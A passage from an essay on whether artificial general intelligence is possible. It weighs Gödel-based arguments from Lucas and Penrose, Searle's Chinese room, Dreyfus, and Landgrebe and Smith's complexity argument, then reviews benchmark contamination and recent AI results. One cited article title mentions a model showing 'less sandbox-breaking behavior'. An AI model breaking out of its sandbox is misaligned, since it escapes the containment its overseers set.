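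So learning, memory and tool use probably weren't the lucky steps, but two others could have been. Nervous systems seem to have evolved only once, before all these lines split, and nobody knows how improbable that was. And no other surviving line has gone from the level of a crow to the level of a human. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because humans have wiped out many competitors and may have taken the niche. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could still have been extremely hard to evolve, but that the record rules out many particular ways in which it could have been hard.

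Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets, AGI would still be physically possible, because evolution produced intelligence at least once. Such long odds would only undermine the inference that people can soon repeat what evolution did. They wouldn't affect the emulation argument, since people who copy a brain start with one that evolution has already produced and don't have to get lucky again. Chalmers drew much the same conclusion in 2012, when he relied mainly on emulation and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

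### Prinz's objection

The philosopher Jesse Prinz raised a stranger difficulty in the same symposium. He started from Nick Bostrom's argument that advanced civilisations might run so many simulated worlds that most beings with experiences like ours would be simulated. Prinz reasoned that if Chalmers is right that superintelligence is likely, it has probably already arrived, and people today are living in one of its simulations. The simulation's creators would then be likely to destroy them before they could build a superintelligence that threatened those creators. If people are not simulated, disease, environmental destruction or weapons may kill them before they can build a superintelligence. Awret summarises the dilemma as humanity being doomed in both cases.

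Chalmers replied that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once, leave them unattended, and only collect the statistics at the end. A simulated world that nobody watches has few ways to affect anyone outside it, so its creators would have little reason to shut it down. He accepted that the ordinary disasters might happen, but his conclusion had always applied only if nothing prevented people from using their abilities.

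That reply is enough for the question of whether AGI is possible. Prinz gives reasons why people might never build AGI, but none of them shows that it couldn't be built. The simulation half of his dilemma even requires that AGI be possible, since if people today are simulated, somebody has already built computers that run human minds.

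## Objections from Gödel's theorem and from understanding

Some critics of AI think brains can do something that computers cannot. If they are right, no amount of computing power would let a computer match people. Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove such a claim, because "computable" is a mathematical notion. The best-known attempt uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle argued instead that a computer could give all the right answers and still understand nothing.

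### Gödel's incompleteness theorem

A formal system has starting statements, called axioms, and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system that can do a certain amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*).

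Gödel's theorem depends on all its conditions. The system must be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial, because an inconsistent system proves everything, true or false. It must be strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, because some weaker systems can settle every question they can express. A mechanical procedure must also be able to list the axioms. Otherwise someone could take every truth of arithmetic as an axiom, and the system would prove them all.

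Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. He then needed a statement about itself. Consider this formula, which has a gap in it:

*The statement that results from writing the number ___ in the gap of the formula with that number has no proof.*

Suppose this formula is number 5,000 (the real number would be enormous). Writing 5,000 in the gap produces a statement that means "this statement has no proof." Logicians call this statement the system's Gödel sentence, or G.

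If the system could prove G, it could also check that proof by arithmetic and so prove that G has a proof. But G is the statement that G has no proof in the system, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, which makes G true. A system that proves only truths can't prove the denial of G either.

The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G. This gives Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

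### Lucas's argument

The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from the first theorem that minds are not machines:

1. A machine has finitely many parts and follows definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and can do arithmetic, the machine cannot produce its Gödel sentence as true.
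3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So a mind can do something that this machine cannot.
5. The same is true of every machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but that makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Programming the machine to keep adding such sentences doesn't help, because it would still follow definite rules and so still have a Gödel sentence. Lucas compares the contest to a game in which his opponent must first specify a machine and Lucas then finds its weak point.

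Turing (1950) had already answered an argument of this kind. He agreed that any particular machine will answer some questions wrongly or not at all, but said nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers too. He also called outdoing one machine a "petty triumph", since another machine might get the question right. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are superior. He argued that if a mind can do even one trivial thing that a given machine can't, the two are different.

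That reply is fair, but it depends on people being able to see that the Gödel sentence, G, is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if the system is consistent*, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. Mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but a program that reproduced human reasoning might be as complicated as a brain. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, sees no reason to think that people could tell whether such a system is consistent. If human reasoning is a consistent formal system, people should expect to be unable to prove its consistency.

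The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they withdraw when they notice them, while an inconsistent system would assert anything at all. He added that people have to assume their own consistency to think at all.

But resolving to remove contradictions is different from knowing that none are left. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to be contradictory. In *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians widely accepted it until Percy Heawood found a flaw in 1890. Russell and Norvig also offer the sentence "J. R. Lucas cannot consistently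 assert that this sentence is true." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this doesn't make him a different kind of being.

Lucas also claims that a machine that makes mistakes and corrects them would still be subject to Gödel's result. A simple program is a counterexample. It starts by accepting every statement of the form "this computation never stops", and withdraws a statement if the computation stops. Its final answer on every such statement is correct. The Gödel sentence of a formal system has this form, because it amounts to the claim that a search for a certain proof never ends. So the program accepts the Gödel sentence of every consistent system and never withdraws it. This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, which is about statements that a system proves and cannot later withdraw.

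The program can never determine which of its current conclusions will last, and it can't handle more complicated kinds of statement. But people are in a similar position. Lucas says the most they can have is an arithmetic that is consistent as far as they know.

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, makes a different objection to the argument. Gödel's second theorem concerns a single formula, which states that no number at all encodes a proof of a contradiction. Artemov replaces it with an infinite series of statements, one for each ordinary number: 0 doesn't encode such a proof, 1 doesn't, and so on. Standard arithmetic can prove that a certain procedure yields a proof of every statement in the series. Artemov regards this as a proof of consistency in the sense the mathematician David Hilbert originally intended, and says it dismantles the arguments of Lucas and the mathematical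 physicist Roger Penrose.

The result weakens Lucas's claim that only a mind can reflect on its own consistency. However, standard arithmetic still can't prove its Gödel sentence, so the limit Lucas started from remains. He also never shows that people are free of this limit, which is the more basic problem with his argument.

### Penrose's version

Penrose developed the argument in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*. An algorithm is sound if everything it proves is true, and Penrose first concludes that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm they can know to be sound. Chalmers agrees with this cautious conclusion. But mathematicians might still use a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound, a possibility Gödel couldn't rule out.

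Penrose (1996), replying to Chalmers and other critics, calls the idea of an unknowable algorithm far-fetched, because it would have to settle questions beyond the reach of standard set theory, and those questions made no difference to our ancestors' survival. He thinks natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, which he believes is not computational. But selection could equally have favoured a general ability to reason that is computational. Penrose also grants that the unknowable algorithm is logically possible, so this part of his case is about plausibility and doesn't prove that AI is impossible.

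He has a more ambitious argument, which Chalmers thinks most commentators missed. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof available to me. In short, "I am F".
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound and its Gödel sentence is true.
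4. F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But I have just established it using only my own methods and the assumption that I am F, which are exactly what F′ contains.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

This argument requires only that mathematicians be certain their own methods are sound, not that anyone inspect a huge program and judge it consistent. Chalmers found the argument challenging but concluded that this certainty leads to a contradiction by itself. Suppose a reasoner who is certain of being sound considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". Believing it would make the reasoner unsound, so the reasoner concludes that they don't believe it. But that is what the sentence says, so they believe it after all. The contradiction arises whether or not the reasoner is a computer, so Penrose can't blame it on the assumption that people are computers.

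Penrose's best defence is to consider only P-sentences, his term for statements that a particular computation never stops. A reasoner that makes claims only about P-sentences can trust itself without contradiction, because "I do not believe this sentence" is not a P-sentence.

That is true only if the reasoner is not a computer. If it is a computer, the claim that it will never assert a given sentence means that a search through all its assertions never finds that sentence. This claim is a P-sentence, so the contradiction returns. The defence does establish that if people can be certain that their methods never endorse a false P-sentence, then no program they could examine captures those methods. The argument now depends on whether people can have that certainty.

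Penrose says that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, the whole of science would collapse. But science only needs mathematics to be reliable, and it survived the discovery that naive set theory was inconsistent. He also says he is describing an ideal in which mathematicians have corrected all their errors, and he accepts that real mathematicians fall short of it, but AGI only has to match the real ones. Penrose asks how real mathematicians could strive for a non-computable ideal if they were computers themselves. The program that accepts statements and later withdraws some of them works toward such an ideal, since no computer can list the statements it will never withdraw.

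### If Penrose were right

If the argument worked, it would count directly against the possibility of computers that match human behaviour. The London Review of Books' review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* says it follows that computers will never pass the Turing test. Penrose doubted that a computer-controlled robot could manage the easy, intelligent-sounding conversation of the robot in his book. Chatbots now hold such conversations every day, which doesn't refute the mathematics but is evidence against his view of what computers can do.

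Penrose's view also requires new physics. Computers can in principle calculate what standard quantum theory predicts, so he expects a future theory uniting quantum theory with gravity to include processes that no Turing machine can simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the brain uses such processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Proteins there would be in several shapes at once until they settled into one combination, and no computer could calculate which one. Penrose admits that nobody has found the new theory, and that it is hard to explain how delicate quantum states could last inside microtubules or spread from one neuron to the next.

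The argument may also prove too much. Penrose notes that it also applies to machines with an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers certain questions no computer can. It even applies to a long series of ever more powerful oracles. So his missing theory has to go beyond all of these too, and he calls the kind of understanding it must explain "very mysterious".

Even this would not make AGI impossible, since engineers could use the same physics, as Chalmers pointed out. Penrose agrees. In Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man*, he says that people who knew how to harness this physics could in principle build a "genuinely intelligent" device that is not human and perhaps not biological, though it would not work by computing.

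Lucas makes a similar concession. He accepts that a sufficiently complicated system of "valves and relays" might begin to have a mind of its own, but he would no longer call it a machine. Under the definition of AGI used here, it would count as one. So the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* goes too far when it says that Lucas's argument, if correct, would rule out building any machine with human cognitive abilities. The argument would rule out only machines that work like a Turing machine. That would still matter in practice, because today's AI runs on ordinary computers, so AGI would have to wait for a discovery in physics.

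### The Chinese room

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes objections about a system's inputs and outputs from objections about its algorithm or its physical structure. Penrose's objection, unlike Searle's, concerns inputs and outputs, because he thinks a computer would give worse answers than a person would.

Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back fluent answers without understanding a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program does the same thing, so running a program is not enough for understanding. In the usual terms, his claim is that syntax (rules for arranging symbols) does not produce semantics (meaning).

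*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a Chinese speaker could ask the room to add any two numbers, so the rulebook must contain a general method of addition and not just stored replies like those in Block's table.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system, like a single region of a brain, and the whole system of man, rulebook and room understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

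Defenders of the systems reply can say that the man's head now holds two systems. If someone asks him in English whether he understands Chinese, he says no. If they ask in Chinese, the rules make him write that he does. His English answer can't settle the dispute over whether anything in him understands Chinese. Intuitions about the man may also be unreliable, because the scene is hard to imagine properly. A language model can perform trillions of arithmetic steps to write a few sentences, and a man doing one step per second would need over 30,000 years for each trillion.

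We can decide whether AGI is possible without settling whether a machine really understands, because Searle's thought experiment assumes a room that answers as well as a Chinese speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives his narrow conclusion as the claim that a program may make a computer appear to understand language without really understanding it. AGI, as defined here, only requires the machine to do the tasks, such as writing a letter in Chinese, whether or not it understands them.

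Searle also remarked that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet. Russell and Norvig reply that a simulation of addition is addition. Translation and legal drafting are like addition in this respect, because the customer wants the text and a program can produce it. Plumbing is more like the storm, since simulating a repair doesn't fix the pipe, but a program that controls a robot can fix a real pipe.

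This objection also doesn't affect the question of control. If the room's messages go to a bank or a power station, they can move money or open valves whether or not anything in the room understands them. People would still need to be able to correct and stop the system.

A lack of understanding could matter if it made a machine fail at tasks. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that defines symbols only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers remain deeply divided over whether language models understand what they read and write. If models fail for this reason, people can find out by testing them on the tasks, but not from the Chinese room thought experiment, in which Searle assumed there were no such failures.

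Turing had answered a related objection in 1950. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that by this standard the only way to be sure that anyone thinks is to be that person. He pointed out that people instead follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He agreed that consciousness is mysterious but didn't think anyone had to solve that mystery before finding out what machines can do.

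### Dreyfus's objection

Turing also considered the argument that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. A driver might have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but that rule doesn't say what to do if both light up at once. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every case. But he distinguished these rules, which people can consciously follow, from the laws of nature that govern their bodies. A person could lack a complete set of conscious rules and still be a machine.

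The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known version of this objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that human skill depends on a background of experience that nobody can write down as facts and rules. A chess grandmaster, he said, just sees the right move without working it out. Unlike Searle, Dreyfus was talking about what computers can do, so his objection bears on AGI.

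Dreyfus's argument works only against one way of building AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules and the computer reasons from them logically. Russell and Norvig point out that other methods, such as neural networks that learn from examples, don't need anyone to state the rules of a skill. It also doesn't matter that a grandmaster can't explain where a move comes from, because something in the grandmaster's brain still produces it. Dreyfus had a good case that people couldn't reach AGI by writing rules by hand, but his argument leaves open whether another method could produce AGI and whether people could control the result.

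## Whether the brain is too complex to model, and what existing machines show

Dreyfus's objection applies to programs made of hand-written rules. Landgrebe and Smith think every method will fail, because computers can only carry out mathematical models and nobody can make an adequate model of human intelligence. Rapaport sets out the argument of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, step by step. Its core is this:

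1. People can engineer human-level intelligence only by emulating the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how that system behaves.
2. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
3. Nobody can model a complex system well enough to do this.
4. So AGI is impossible.

Faster computers would not help, on this view, because what is missing is the model and not the power to run it.

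### What "complex" means here

A jet engine is complicated, but engineers have equations that predict what it will do. Landgrebe and Smith call such things logic systems. They use "complex" for systems with certain other features, and Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, goes through the seven they name:

- The system's boundaries and the kinds of parts it contains change over time.
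- Different parts interact in different ways, and a part can change its function.
- Several of the basic forces of physics act in it together.
- It is non-ergodic, a term explained below.
- An outside supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- Its behaviour depends on its surroundings, and the line between the two keeps moving.
- It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones.

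Living things have all seven.

Landgrebe and Smith offer a short argument that no program can model such a system. A program is a logic system, they reason, so anything it models adequately must be one too. Simon replies that this confuses a model with the thing it describes. A flat map, for example, can describe a mountain. Simple programs can also be hard to predict. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells switches on and off according to a few rules about neighbouring cells, yet the way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it.

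The case for the third step therefore mostly surveys the kinds of mathematics people now have and explains why each falls short. Some of the failures are real, since no one can predict whether it will rain on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now. But Simon also gives an example where approximation works. The paths of three bodies that attract one another have no general formula and can be chaotic, but NASA has landed a spacecraft on an asteroid and brought samples back to Earth.

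Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of an adequate model permits any error that makes no difference to the model's purpose. To establish the third step, they therefore have to show that every model of human intelligence would be too inexact for human-level work, which is much harder than showing that every model would be inexact.

### Ergodicity and a losing bet

The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one long run of it gives the same average as many separate runs. Rolling a die is an example. One person who rolls it ten thousand times and ten thousand people who roll it once each will all but certainly get an average close to 3.5. In symbols, if X(t) is the quantity at time t and E[X] is its average over all possible runs, then

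(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞.

A process is non-ergodic for a given quantity if the average along a single run never settles, or settles on a different value from the average across many runs. This can happen when the process has separate regions and a run that starts in one never reaches the others.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory. A player tosses a fair coin over and over. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The two factors average (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 percent a round. But a player who keeps going gets about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The player therefore loses about 5 percent a round, since √0.9 ≈ 0.949.

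For players who start with $100, the two averages soon separate:

| Rounds | Average over all players | Typical (median) player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | About $13,150 | About $0.52 |

After 100 rounds a player needs at least 56 heads to be ahead, and only about 14 percent of players get that many. The average stays high because a few players win enormous fortunes. Someone who had studied only the average would therefore advise everybody to play, and most of those who did would be ruined.

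### Whether this defeats learning from data

Today's AI systems learn from examples. Suppose there are n of them, each with an input xᵢ and a correct output yᵢ. Training adjusts the system f to reduce its average error,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how bad each error is. What people care about is the error on future cases. The training error is a reliable guide to that only if future cases come from the same source as the examples, in the same proportions.

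Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the situations a machine encounters after training will differ from those in its data. In a conversation, for instance, each remark changes the context and what the speakers are trying to do. If they are right, a low error in training would not guarantee a low error in use.

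However, a non-ergodic process can be easy to learn, as the coin bet shows. Peters points out that the right quantity to average is the logarithm of the growth factor, which comes to (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6) / 2 ≈ −0.053 per round, whether one watches a single player for years or a crowd for one round. Anyone with a record of the tosses could discover this. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the bet is simple but say that real complex systems are different because they lack recurring patterns. In that case the lack of patterns would defeat learning, and showing that a system is non-ergodic does not show that it lacks patterns.

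Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) tested the point in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, using transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. They generated each training sequence by drawing one coin from a bag of coins with different biases and tossing only that coin. This process is non-ergodic because a long run of tosses reveals the bias of one coin, not the average bias of the bag. The networks learned to use earlier tosses in a sequence to predict later ones. With a very large number of coins, theory predicts that the avoidable uncertainty after ℓ tosses is about 1/(2ℓ), so it halves whenever the number of tosses doubles. The networks came close to the predicted curves.

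Similarly, a passage of text that has already mentioned Mr. Dursley probably comes from a Harry Potter book, so the next "Mr." is unlikely to be followed by "Wonka".

The test sequences in these experiments came from the same bag as the training sequences, so the results don't show that a network can handle a source unlike any in its training data. They do show that non-ergodicity is different from a change in the data, and Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on such a change. The world does change, and nothing guarantees that what a system has learned will still apply, but it may. Doctors who trained before 2019 had no assurance that their knowledge would help with COVID-19, and much of it did.

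Some defenders of AI make the opposite mistake and treat the universal approximation theorem as if it settled the matter. The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of artificial neurons between input and output. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance ε, some such network g satisfies |f(x) − g(x)| < ε throughout the region. Landgrebe and Smith rightly object that this proves only that the network exists, and training might never find it. The theorem also assumes a fixed function, whereas the right response to a situation may keep changing. So mathematics leaves open how much networks can learn, and people have to find out by building and testing them.

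Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains, unlike computers, can respond well to new situations without preparation. Simon replies that this depends on what "respond well" means. If it means mastering complex systems, people can't do it. Most investors fail to beat the stock market, and people unsure of the weather pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, people can do it, but so can computers. Anyone who thinks people have a further ability needs to name a task that depends on it.

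### Rapaport's reply

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and say it is impossible "for a priori reasons of mathematics". Rapaport objects that they offer no mathematical proof. They try to rule out future methods by citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities for the view that the necessary revolution in mathematics will never come. Rapaport concludes that they have shown, at most, that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematics.

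In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith still claim that no machine will *ever* achieve AGI. But their argument depends on which models people can obtain in practice, and that can change.

Rapaport also rejects the first step, because AGI doesn't have to work the way a brain does. He compares the argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, even though a rocket can get there.

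Even if emulation were the only way, it would not have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't have it, and Rapaport suggests judging the cars by their number of serious accidents instead. People also misunderstand puns and respond badly in emergencies. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only needs to fall within it.

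Rapaport wrongly treats "adequate" as meaning "perfect", which is stricter than Landgrebe and Smith's definition. But their conclusion doesn't follow from the looser definition either. As Simon points out, no one can predict more than a few hours ahead exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but a computer can generate a hurricane that behaves like a typical one. Similarly, it may be impossible to predict what a certain person will choose, but still possible to build something as intelligent as that person.

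Simon also mentions the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler that musicians used to make music even though it could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer.

People who train neural networks already build systems whose behaviour they can't fully predict. The training procedure they write produces billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Landgrebe and Smith count the finished network as an "implicit" model. That is a reasonable use of "model", but it makes their third step the empirical claim that no training procedure will ever produce a network good enough for human-level work.

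### The dispute over benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Scores on many benchmarks have risen quickly, but Landgrebe and Smith argue that the rise is poor evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects. A system reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and automatic tests then check the change. The best systems solved about 80 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that engineers had reviewed.

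OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this coding benchmark. Its staff examined 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for repairs that nobody had asked for.

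The company also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one problem and its solution when given only the problem's identification number.

Tests that reject correct work lower a system's score, while leaked answers raise it. About 82 of the 500 problems have flawed tests, so a system that had never seen the answers would struggle to score above roughly 84 percent, however skilled it was. Because some answers have also leaked, nobody can tell how much of an 80 percent score reflects ability.

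Landgrebe and Smith contrast this with SWE-bench Pro, a later test designed to limit leaks, on which leading models scored about 23 percent when it came out. They acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder. But the best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI then audited this test too, estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation, so neither the early low score nor the later high one is solid evidence.

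The problem extends beyond programming. Landgrebe and Smith cite tests in which researchers hid wrong options from multiple-choice questions and commercial models could guess the missing options, which suggests that the models had seen the questions before. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Models that grade other models' answers also tend to favour longer ones. Landgrebe and Smith see these as examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

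They write that bad benchmarks weaken the evidence for general ability but don't show that the ability is missing. They expect machines to fail tests with new material that developers can't train for, because in their view a machine can't handle sequences of words or symbols that weren't in its training data.

### Results that leaked answers cannot explain

An open problem in mathematics has no known answer that an AI could have copied from its training data. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about how many steps it takes to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), the number of steps grows as n^2.25, and no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so repeating their view would have given the wrong answer. Lean, a program that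 checks proofs line by line, confirmed the exponent.

The same month, an OpenAI system disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, one of the two big open problems in optimisation according to Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). Lean checked that proof too. On 4 December OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional spaces. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result is proved in Lean.

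In a broader test, *TheoPhysEval*, the physicists Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations on topics from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less, but the group doubts that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search, at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 right without it.

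Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their own solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that a few answers leaked. A few leaks would not account for 49 correct answers out of 50. Most of the problems required adapting a published method to a new case, so knowing the literature helped. The models did only slightly worse without web access, which suggests that they had memorised much of that literature. But physicists also learn methods from books and papers and then apply them to new cases.

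These results contradict the prediction that machines can't handle sequences missing from their training data, since a new proof is such a sequence. The results are weaker evidence against the rest of the complexity argument, because mathematics and well-defined physics problems have fixed rules, and Landgrebe and Smith never denied that computers can handle logic systems. More open-ended tasks test their claim more directly.

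One of these is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI systems real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Judges decide whether the result is at least as good as the professional's, and there is no answer key to memorise. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models scored about 21 percent.

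ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to what Landgrebe and Smith call intelligence. It puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments where it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. In March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

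Goodhart's law may apply here too, because developers knew about the test and could have trained their models on similar games. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100 percent with software adapted to OpenAI's models, so the result depends partly on that software. Still, training on similar games helps in a new one only if the model can apply what it learned, and Landgrebe and Smith's argument gives no reason to expect a model to do that so well.

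### What remains undone

None of these systems is an AGI as defined here, because even the best one falls short of a professional on more than half of the freelance projects. In February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues argued that language models already have human-level intelligence, which readers debated under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). Their claim may be right on a looser definition that doesn't require matching people at every task.

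Programming shows a similar gap. FrontierCode 2.0 grades changes to software by whether its maintainers would accept them, a higher standard than passing automatic tests. Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* reports Anthropic's figure of 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 32.4 percent for the previous version. Landgrebe and Smith say code from language models has high error rates, though they add in a footnote that the models are very effective at programming if people review the output carefully.

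In science, machines are better at answering questions than at choosing them. Chandra and colleagues wrote in October that AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They note that physicists first have to build a theory, choose the right questions to ask about it and turn those questions into calculations. The researchers' own test begins only after those steps.

A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes and quantum gravity, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). For one of them, it worked largely on its own to complete a calculation from 2003 that had been too laborious to finish. This goes beyond the exercises in the test, but people had already posed the problem.

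Existing machines fall furthest short in physical work. Landgrebe and Smith think machines will never acquire the practical skills that people use without conscious thought, because no suitable training data could exist. Robots can generate some of that data by practising in simulation, and Newsbricks reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on a simulated robotics test, against 27.6 percent for its predecessor. But simulations are far tidier than real settings, and no result described here comes close to showing that a machine can do the work of a nurse or a plumber.

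This record undermines Landgrebe and Smith's reason for claiming that AGI is impossible, which is that machines can't deal with new situations. If that were true, machines' scores on tests built around such situations should have stayed low, but they rose steeply within months. Only a working AGI would refute the claim itself. Someone could still hold that progress will stop short of AGI, but they would need to explain why it will stop there and not earlier.

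### Forecasts

Experts who accept that AGI is possible still disagree about when it will arrive. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events.

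This standard is higher than AGI in one way, because matching an average professional would not be enough, and lower in another, because the machine would not have to do physical work such as fixing a pipe. The dates also leave out any chance that the milestone won't be reached by 2100, because the question was asked on the assumption that it would be.

People inside the industry expect faster progress. In surveys from August 2026, published as *The AI expectations gap*, 91 percent of the Anthropic staff who responded thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Anthropic's staff see new models early, but they also have a financial and professional stake in the answer. A system could make such a discovery without being able to do most human jobs, so their forecast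 doesn't contradict a date of 2050 for the broader milestone.

The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May, when ARC-AGI-3 was weeks old and before the proofs and the freelance results from November were published. Those forecasters may give earlier dates if polled again.

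## Whether learning to act like a human is too costly to compute

People who forecast AGI assume that the computing resources it requires will be available. Some critics accept that a computer could in principle do everything a brain does, but think this would take too many resources in practice. One argument is about the resources needed to find the right program by learning from data, and another is about those needed to run a copy of the brain on electronic chips.

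### Intractable problems

Suppose a freight company has 100 parcels and wants to know whether some of them together weigh exactly 500 kilograms. A computer could try every combination. Each parcel is either in or out, so n parcels have 2ⁿ combinations, and each extra parcel doubles the work. At a billion combinations a second, the search takes this long:

| Parcels | Combinations | Time |
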